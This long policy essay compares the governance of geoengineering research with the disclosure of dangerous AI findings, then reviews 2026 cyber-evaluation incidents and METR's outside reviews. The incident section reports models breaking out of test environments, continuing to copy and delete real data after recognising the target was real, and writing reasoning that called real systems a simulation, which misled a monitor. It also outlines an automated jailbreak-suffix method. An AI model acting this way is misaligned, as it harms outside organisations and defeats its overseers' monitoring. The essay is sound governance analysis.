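These experiments give fairly consistent evidence that learning about solar geoengineering does not make ordinary people abandon efforts to cut emissions. Merk explicitly leaves open whether it has that effect on governments.

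Governments and companies face different incentives from the people in these experiments. A person in the German experiment who skipped an offset saved €1. A government that delays a carbon tax may avoid losing an election, and an oil company that persuades it to delay may earn billions. Neither has to believe that artificial cooling will work, because the possibility that it might is enough to justify waiting. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that "crowding out" is a more accurate name for the problem than "moral hazard", calls it "clearly real", and predicts that vested interests will exploit it. The experiments don't contradict this, because a few powerful organisations could delay climate policy even if the average citizen became slightly more careful.

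Merk's participants read one balanced text on the risks and benefits of SAI. In a political campaign, people might instead hear from a company selling the technology, or a politician looking for an alternative to an unpopular tax, who would emphasise the benefits and repeat them for years. People may also stop finding the idea alarming once it is familiar, and an hour-long experiment can't show whether they do.

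The games leave out much of politics too. Cherry's players could not talk to each other, knew exactly what geoengineering would do, and joined a new group after every round. Governments negotiate with the same countries for decades and disagree about the facts. The game is good evidence that the threat of someone else overusing geoengineering can encourage mitigation, but we can't tell from it how strong that effect would be between countries.

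Where people live may also matter. The offset experiment was in Germany, and the carbon-tax survey and Cherry's first game were in the United States. Baum and colleagues found more concern about moral hazard in the Global South. That concern might reflect experience of how rich countries have behaved, which an experiment on German consumers wouldn't measure.

### Moral hazard among AI developers

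In AI, the developers are the ones who might take more risks because of safety research. A company that thinks a new safeguard has made its model safe might shorten its testing or release the model sooner. The geoengineering experiments are a poor guide to this because their participants had little to gain from taking less care. Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races describes the incentive better, but it is only theoretical.

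A direct test would compare what developers did before and after someone published a better safeguard. Companies have the necessary records, including how long they tested each model and which risks they accepted. Researchers could also adapt Cherry's game. Players would race to release a product that becomes safer the longer they wait, and researchers would give half of them a safety tool to see whether they release sooner. A game would be cheaper, but it would still be hard to generalize from its players to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

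The risk of moral hazard probably depends on the type of research. News that a model can break into company networks gives a developer little reason to relax. A published defence is more likely to create moral hazard because developers may think the problem is solved. The fear of moral hazard is therefore a weak reason to withhold a dangerous-capability finding, but a better reason to test a new safeguard thoroughly before recommending it. A safety team that kept a useful defence private because it expected other developers to become reckless could make the same mistake as the policymakers in Andrews's game.

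*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that research institutions should check work for possible harms before publication. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, it was easier to support review in general than to agree on who should do it, as participants in Phoenix found. Researchers may also be less supportive when a reviewer delays their own paper.

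Public polls on disclosure could easily have the same problem. If asked whether AI companies should reveal the risks they find, most people will probably say yes, just as people at the American forums wanted openness. Pollsters would get more useful answers by asking about a specific choice, such as whether a laboratory should publish a jailbreak immediately, wait 90 days for the developer to fix it, or withhold the wording indefinitely if no fix is possible.

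### Consulting people who can't see the details

Participants in the SPICE workshops wanted the team to be completely open. An AI laboratory can't be that open about a working jailbreak, because showing it to 32 members of the public would be close to publishing it. But most of what the participants wanted to know did not depend on technical details, such as why the research was necessary, who would oversee it, and what would happen next. A laboratory could explain what kind of system is vulnerable, whether anyone can fix it, who has seen the method, and when it expects to publish more.

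People could also help set general rules in advance. Organisers could show them an old jailbreak that no longer works and ask whom the researchers should have told and how long they should have waited before publishing. The format of the American forums, in which each table assembled a plan from a set of options, would suit this well. Setting rules in advance would avoid delays, since a workshop can take months to organise, while a developer may fix a flaw in weeks.

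The public can't check a laboratory's reasons for withholding a result without seeing it, so somebody independent has to look. Fitzgerald, Van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance*, suggest that climate engineering could learn from controversial medical research by introducing an oversight mechanism and a specialised review system. Medicine also has a precedent for handling confidential results. In many drug trials, a small independent committee sees interim results that the patients and their doctors don't, and can recommend stopping the trial. Patients agree to take part knowing that they won't see those results.

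In an AI version, the public could help choose the reviewers and decide what they should consider, while only the reviewers would see the dangerous material. The American forums suggest that people would welcome an independent committee but might struggle to agree on its members. This process would not amount to consent from everyone a jailbreak might harm, since most of them would have had no part in choosing the reviewers.

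## How dangerous AI findings have been disclosed

Researchers who find a dangerous flaw in an AI system or in ordinary software can usually give the details to its maintainers without making them public. Cases since 2019 differ in who heard first, how long the researchers delayed publication, what they withheld, who decided, and whether the public knew that something was missing. Enough time has passed in some cases to compare the original fear with what happened.

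### The fears of 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so it released only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI worked with four outside research groups during those nine months, including one at the Middlebury Institute that studied how extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

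The fear was probably exaggerated for that model, though not necessarily for the much better ones that followed. The restraint lasted about six months. In June a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had copied the model, then decided not to release his version. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, Leahy's caution made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs. OpenAI still benefited from the delay because it spent the time on research.

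*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American drug company. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company's scientists set software that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists published an account of the experiment as a warning but withheld the list of molecules.

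The researchers had not examined whether anyone could make the new molecules, which is usually the harder part of building a chemical weapon. The fear is therefore still largely untested, and nobody could responsibly test it by making the molecules. Withholding the list of molecules did little to hinder defenders. But the paper still carried what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because a chemist with similar software could repeat the experiment from a general description.

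Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) withheld much less. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, they described a program that searches for strings of characters that make a chatbot comply with a forbidden request when added to it. They developed the strings on open models and found that many also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the main developers shortly before publication, then released the paper and the code. They said they did so because similar methods already existed and any dedicated team could have found this one.

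The early warning let developers block the published strings quickly, but the underlying weakness remained, and the program could generate new strings. Other researchers later used the code as a standard test for new defences, as Zou and colleagues had hoped. It is hard to say how much harm the release did, because people who wanted to misuse chatbots already had simpler jailbreaks.

### A repair before publication

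The most complete example of coordinated disclosure in AI safety concerns biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is requesting part of a dangerous toxin or virus, mainly by looking for sequences that resemble known threats. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, asked whether AI could redesign a toxin so that it kept its structure but had a sequence the software would not flag.

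The team, led from Microsoft, used openly available design tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. They did this only on computers, without making any of the proteins. Many variants got past the screening software. The researchers told government officials, DNA companies and the software's makers. The makers wrote and distributed updates before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began. On average, the updated software caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The remaining 3% may include some that would work, though a computer prediction can't establish that.

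The paper describes the problem, the results and an outline of the method. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who is requesting material and why, and releases it in tiers according to how dangerous it is. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to continue this service. *Science* agreed to the arrangement, so readers know what is missing and where to apply for it.

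The design tools were already public and nobody could recall them. The repair was still possible because an attacker also needs the DNA, which most attackers would have to order from a company, and the companies could improve their checks. These checks don't cover a company that refuses to screen its orders, or a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine.

### Restricting the model instead of the paper

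In 2026 Anthropic applied managed access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave it to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, which let them look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The public knew that the model existed and that most people could not use it.

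Confidentiality made the programme less useful to everyone else. Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* reports that the first agreements, which the partners had requested, restricted what they could share. Anthropic later allowed them to share findings, tools and code with outside security teams, regulators, the media and open-source maintainers. The maintainers matter most for repairs, because a partner may find a flaw in open-source software that thousands of other companies also use.

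Anthropic also had trouble keeping the model secret. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files on the open internet, including a draft announcement of the model. Files were public by default, and nobody had changed the setting. spbavarva's *Unauthorized Group Claimed to Have Gained Access to Anthropic's Restricted Mythos* summarises a later TechCrunch report that outsiders had gained access to the model itself. Anthropic was investigating and said it had no evidence that its internal systems were compromised.

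Digital Watch also asks whether a few private companies should hold such a model, and whether informal contact with governments is enough oversight. Anthropic chose the partners, so it also chose whose systems got protection first. IBBIS has a narrower role and sells no product, which makes its refusals easier to trust.

### When word got out before the fix

PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its maintainers were preparing fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after AI-assisted audits. Everyone who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep them secret until the fixes' planned release on 22 October.

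*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the agreement collapsed. On 20 October an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on a discussion site and was removed, but people had already copied it. A screenshot of an attack tool and a short video also leaked. Then the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws were real. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

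One flaw was severe, as rumoured, since an attacker could use it to take over a web server without a password. But most of the rumoured details that people needed in order to respond were wrong. People kept recommending a change to one setting, and nobody mentioned the measure that could have protected servers for a day. A leak can therefore give defenders a reason to panic without the information they need. Once a secret has leaked, the people who hold the correct details should probably publish the protective ones immediately.

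Attacks apparently began before the public leak, which complicates the case against the leakers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, three days before the leak. Either someone had found the flaw independently or details had already leaked privately. Mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released, when anyone could study what they changed and many servers were still running outdated versions.

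A secret like this can easily leak even if everyone involved is careful. If 50 people know about a flaw and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it early, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Telling more defenders speeds up the repair but makes a leak more likely, so a short embargo (an agreement to publish nothing before a set date) is usually safer than a long one.

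Telling maintainers about a bug also doesn't guarantee that they will fix it. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a later review, which found that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. A bug can look minor until somebody works out how to exploit it. As AI makes that easier, maintainers will have to reconsider old reports that they once had good reason to put aside.

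### Publishing weaknesses in cryptography

Most software flaws need a patch, but a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method may require everyone to switch to a different one. The urgency depends on who uses the weakened one. In 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to develop an attack on HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. When it released the results, it also notified a public mailing list run by NIST, the US standards agency.

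HAWK was still a candidate under test, so there was little to repair. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously. Cryptographers expect some candidates to fail, and it is much better that they fail before banks and governments depend on them.

Google DeepMind's findings in November concerned 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. Some systems still use these older, shorter keys. DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack them. Longer keys remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Owners of short keys could already switch to longer ones, and publication gave them another reason to do so.

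The papers that Anthropic published on 30 November could have caused more trouble. They concern lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. A quantum computer could break much of today's encryption if anyone built one large enough. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published the experts' response, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day as the papers.

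Non-specialists could easily have read the papers as news that the replacement for today's encryption was already broken. The group explained that the attack would be faster than older ones only against much larger versions of the new encryption. Against the standards people use, it needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the smallest versions. The group still expected somebody to improve the attack, so it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems that let them replace one method quickly.

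NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Publishing everything was reasonable because no attacker could use the method and cryptographers needed the details to look for better attacks and defences.

Rumours spread even during this short review. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the group's statement before it was public. By the time the statement appeared, Elon Musk was discussing claims that a laboratory had broken a standard form of RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining them. The group's 21 experts come from well-known institutions, so readers had good reason to take its assessment seriously once it was published. Announcing a publication date might have prevented some of the speculation.

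The group also asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. This resembles the Oxford Principles' demand that researchers publish negative results. Publishing a failed attack is usually safe and helps people decide which systems to trust.

### The discoveries that stayed secret

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects government secrets, issued a joint statement with two other federal offices. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the cryptography.

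On the same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). It called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both messages can be true. A method may be too difficult for criminals today and still matter to a government that must keep secrets for decades, because a rival can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. But the agencies did not explain this, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the statements.

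Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on 3 December that the finding was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected criminals would not be able to exploit it. He said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

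The *Financial Times* reported that day that OpenAI and Anthropic were involved, and the companies confirmed it two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

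Without those dates, outsiders can't check how prompt the companies were or calculate how long the public waited. There may be a security reason for omitting them, since a date could help a rival guess which model made the discovery and how much work it took. An independent reviewer could check the dates privately and publish only a conclusion about whether the companies delayed.

The partial disclosure left people to speculate. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process messy and confusing. Some people feared that banks were days from disaster, but specialists saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption and urged calm, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). The security researcher Christopher Soghoian was more worried about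 what people might do in a panic. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he argues that rushing to replace encryption costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline.

Soghoian also objects to who controls the information. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but he thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

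He is right about the conflict of interest. PHP's maintainers have good reason to fix PHP, whereas the NSA may benefit if foreign governments keep using weak encryption. In this case the NSA did warn people, and the companies supported the warning. That is some evidence that it didn't want to keep the weakness for its own use, but nobody without classified access can tell whether it knew about the weakness earlier.

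The companies had planned to change their encryption over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. Britain's NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should change by the end of 2030. Large technology companies can move faster than a hospital or a power station, so the difference doesn't prove that the companies know something worse than they have admitted. Still, an organisation choosing between the two dates would benefit from knowing why they differ.

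### How the cases compare

The table compares the main cases on the five points.

| Case | Told first | Wait | Withheld | Who decided | Did the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Research partners, for early access | Nine months for the full model | Larger versions | OpenAI | Yes |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Conference participants | Some months | List of molecules | Researchers | Yes |
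| Chatbot attack, 2023 | Main developers | Short | Little | Researchers | Little was missing |
| DNA screening, 2025 | Screening firms and officials | About two years from the start of the project | Sensitive data and code | Researchers, *Science* and IBBIS | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Selected partners | No general release at first | The model | Anthropic | Yes |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | PHP maintainers | Until the fix, but word leaked | Technical details | Finders and maintainers | Through the leak |
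| Lattice papers, 2026 | Several cryptographers | Two weeks | Little | Anthropic | Rumours came first |
| Secret cryptography findings, 2026 | US government | No end date announced | Algorithms, methods and dates | The companies, consulting the government | Yes, on 2 December |

The waiting time depended mostly on how long a repair would take. Screening companies needed many months to write and test their updates, and PHP needed a release. The lattice papers were delayed only so that experts could read them, since nothing needed an immediate repair. A single standard delay for all AI findings would therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

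In nearly every case, the people who made the discovery decided what to publish. The DNA project is the main exception, because a journal and an outside organisation had to agree to the restrictions. The Review Group gave the lattice papers a credible outside assessment, but Anthropic chose which results the group saw. Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they consulted has published a comparable assessment of the secret findings.

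Telling the public that something had been left out worked well when the researchers also explained why, and how a qualified person could see it. The December warning gave a general reason but did not say how to get the details. Saying nothing would have been worse, because organisations had to know that their deadlines mattered.

### What geoengineering never had

A software maintainer who learns of a flaw before publication can fix it, but Crutzen had nobody to warn before publishing his essay. The groups geoengineers later consulted couldn't make solar geoengineering safer by learning its details first, though the Saami Council could object to a balloon flight and Alameda's council could stop a spray test. Researchers owed them a say because the work might affect them.

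Software maintainers need early notice of a flaw because they can fix it, and they usually have to know how the attack works to do so. This justifies telling a few people before everyone else, which would look like favouritism in geoengineering, but it doesn't justify letting them keep the finding secret after the repair. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits AI findings only when an affected party can repair the flaw and has a reason to do it.

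The secret cryptography findings only partly meet that condition. No single organisation can replace encryption everywhere, so many companies and governments have to act, and some will be slow. They are more like governments facing a solar geoengineering programme, which would also need years to agree on a response. People who depend on the old encryption bear the burden of the change and the risk of delay, so they have a stronger claim to a say in the timetable than users of a chatbot that its developer can fix overnight.

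### When nobody can fix it

Researchers who find a flaw they can't fix can look for a defence elsewhere. Wittmann's team couldn't change the public design tools, so they went to the companies that make DNA. Similarly, if a jailbreak works on an open-weight model, a bank might add a check before it acts on a request. Sometimes there is no good place to intervene, as with a list of new toxic molecules. Such a list is worth withholding indefinitely, because attackers could use it and few defenders need all of it.

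Defenders who can replace a vulnerable system need a warning, but useful advice tends to reveal the hidden weakness. In December the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. According to Soghoian, at least one expert used that guidance to guess where the weakness lay. Confirming that a valid discovery exists also shows rivals that the search is worthwhile. Advice that covers every older method reveals less than a list of the affected ones, but it leaves organisations unsure what to replace first.

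The secrecy has to last until enough systems have changed, which may not be possible. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses within months. They have not revealed whether they found the same ones, but if they did, another laboratory could probably find them too. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models in general ability, while Britain's deadline for changing even its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of British internet traffic, but many of the remaining systems may be difficult to change.

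Stopping the research would not remove existing weaknesses. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told staff not to use its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Yet the joint statement defends testing models for this ability, because early discovery gives defenders time and other countries also have laboratories. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants only a small, well-secured team to do such work. If the company banned all of this work, it would be unsure how its next model could help an attacker.

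Without publishing the attack, the companies could still let a group like the one that assessed the lattice papers examine the findings and report publicly on how urgent the danger is. They could also set a date for reviewing the secrecy and agree on what would make them publish sooner. Evidence that somebody else was using the method would be a strong reason to publish, because defenders would then need the details more than the companies needed to keep them secret.

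## AI tests that reached real systems, and who reviews them

Disclosure rules deal with what researchers have already found, but an experiment can also do harm while it is running. The AI equivalent of an outdoor experiment is a test in which the model's actions can reach computers or people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that they had run such tests by accident.

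### Tests that were meant to be sealed

A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The testers invent a company, build a practice network for it, and have the model break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for attacks, to see what it can do without them. This is safe only if the practice network has no route to the internet.

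On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three cases within a day. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

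Anthropic had believed that these tests had no internet access, and had told the models so. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open, and neither company had noticed. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either.

The search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August in a set of runs they had overlooked, while collecting records for the evaluation organisation METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September and said it had notified everyone affected.

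| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; it copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran harmful software it had put online, and a security company's database | Treated the signs as part of a simulation and continued | 30 July |
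| Internal research model | One unrelated company | Stopped | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth; the model had tried and failed to abort its task | 9 September |

Anthropic's explanation of the first three cases changed between the two reports. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It accepted the models' written reasoning, which mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise. Its researchers later re-ran the Mythos 5 test from several points, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' own account, and it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness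 as well as the open connection.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress with its first explanation, blaming the misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

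The incident at the UK AI Security Institute was different because testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default.

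In September OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework for disclosing incidents. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a framework should treat facts and explanations differently. An affected organisation needs to know within days what a model did to its systems, but the developer needs much longer to work out why, and probably shouldn't offer lawmakers an explanation until it has.

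### How this differs from an outdoor experiment

The SCoPEx team planned a small release and announced even its equipment flight months in advance. The AI developers did not intend their tests to reach real systems, and found out afterwards that they had. At least one of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, about three months before the company notified anyone, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

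The effects also had no natural limit. A plume of chalk spreads out and becomes harder to detect, but a model that can't reach its target may try other routes. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. The harm an exercise could do is therefore hard to predict from its planned size.

The British test is the closest match to an outdoor experiment, because the testers knew the model could reach the outside world. They had not planned the intrusions, but people outside the test had no chance to object to the risk. The testers could not have consulted them all, since the model could reach almost any system on the internet. Testers who need a live connection could instead limit the model to named systems whose owners have agreed to take part.

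### What should need approval

For most tests, somebody has to check the actual equipment, and a committee's approval can't replace that check. A rule requiring approval for any test with internet access would have covered the British test but none of Anthropic's four, because Anthropic thought those tests had no access. A committee reading the plans would have thought the same and approved them. OpenAI's environment was in fact isolated, and its models got out anyway.

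Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. Beforehand, they should also have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should check that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. They should also tell the model which systems it may access, and use a monitor that can end the run.

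These are sensible engineering rules, and several of them would probably have prevented the July cases. But Anthropic wrote them for its partners after its own incidents, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a given partner follows them.

The incidents give little support for basing approval on a model's capability instead, though stronger models may seem more dangerous. The January case involved an early version of an older model, and in the three July cases the models used basic techniques. Willingness to cause harm also varied between models of similar ability. Anthropic rates its internal research model as roughly equal to Mythos 5, but only the research model stopped. It may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when researchers re-ran the test from earlier points.

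Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that the models could complete only by going out of bounds, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The differences between models are still large enough that a capability score alone would be a poor guide to which tests need watching.

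A rule requiring approval only when researchers deliberately train models to misbehave would have missed all the known intrusions, which came from models that nobody had trained to misbehave. It would also have delayed a useful and apparently safe experiment. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of the company's ordinary models did. Another AI model invented the responses of every system the trained model attacked, so the trained model could not reach a real one.

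It would be best to require approval when a test combines reduced safeguards with real tools, meaning software that lets the model act on live computers. Any such test should pass a technical check of its containment, and somebody outside the research team should also have to consent to any planned connection to outside systems. A very capable model, or one trained to misbehave, would justify stricter containment, but the same people would approve the test. The disadvantage is that testers sometimes want a live connection for realism, since a model may behave differently in an obviously artificial network. A reviewer would have to decide whether that realism is worth the risk to others, much as ARIA's committee asks whether an experiment's scientific value justifies going outdoors.

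### What METR saw

Outside reviewers have mostly examined AI developers' models and safety claims, not individual experiments. METR has done much of this work. Its work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how much a review depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see and publish.

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. A post on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR then reviewed the section on that risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact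 any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

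METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the public version gave too favourable an impression on at least one important point. There can be a good reason to withhold details of a weak monitor, because someone might use them to evade it. But without METR, readers would not have known that the withheld evidence was less favourable than what was published.

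In its study of the July incidents, Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reads records of another model's work, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about half. A human reviewer who sees only a company's explanation of its own conduct could be misled in the same way.

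Access to more complete data can change an investigation's findings. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a newsletter, summarises how researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 AI agents. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The researchers also used AI models to help read the records, but the models often omitted evidence and were too confident.

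In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and used it heavily the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it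 could and could not discuss.

That table is worth copying, because it lets outsiders see which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check. METR's companion review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the company evidently could not remove every unwelcome conclusion.

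### Independence and the power to stop

A week after Amodei's announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

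People also move between the two. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR and warned that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Someone who has worked on a company's safety team knows where to look for problems, but may also share its assumptions. The staff shortage may be easier to fix, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

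The table compares these arrangements with the university committee that reviewed SCoPEx.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx committee | The team's plans, before the experiment | Harvard appointed it | Advisory, but the team promised not to fly without its approval |
| METR, October review | Anthropic's internal risk report, after the period it covered | Outside organisation with social ties to AI companies; Anthropic could veto publication | None |
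| METR, embedded staff | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can use | Same ties; no veto, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models with their safeguards switched off | Government body that relies on developers for access | Can stop its own tests |

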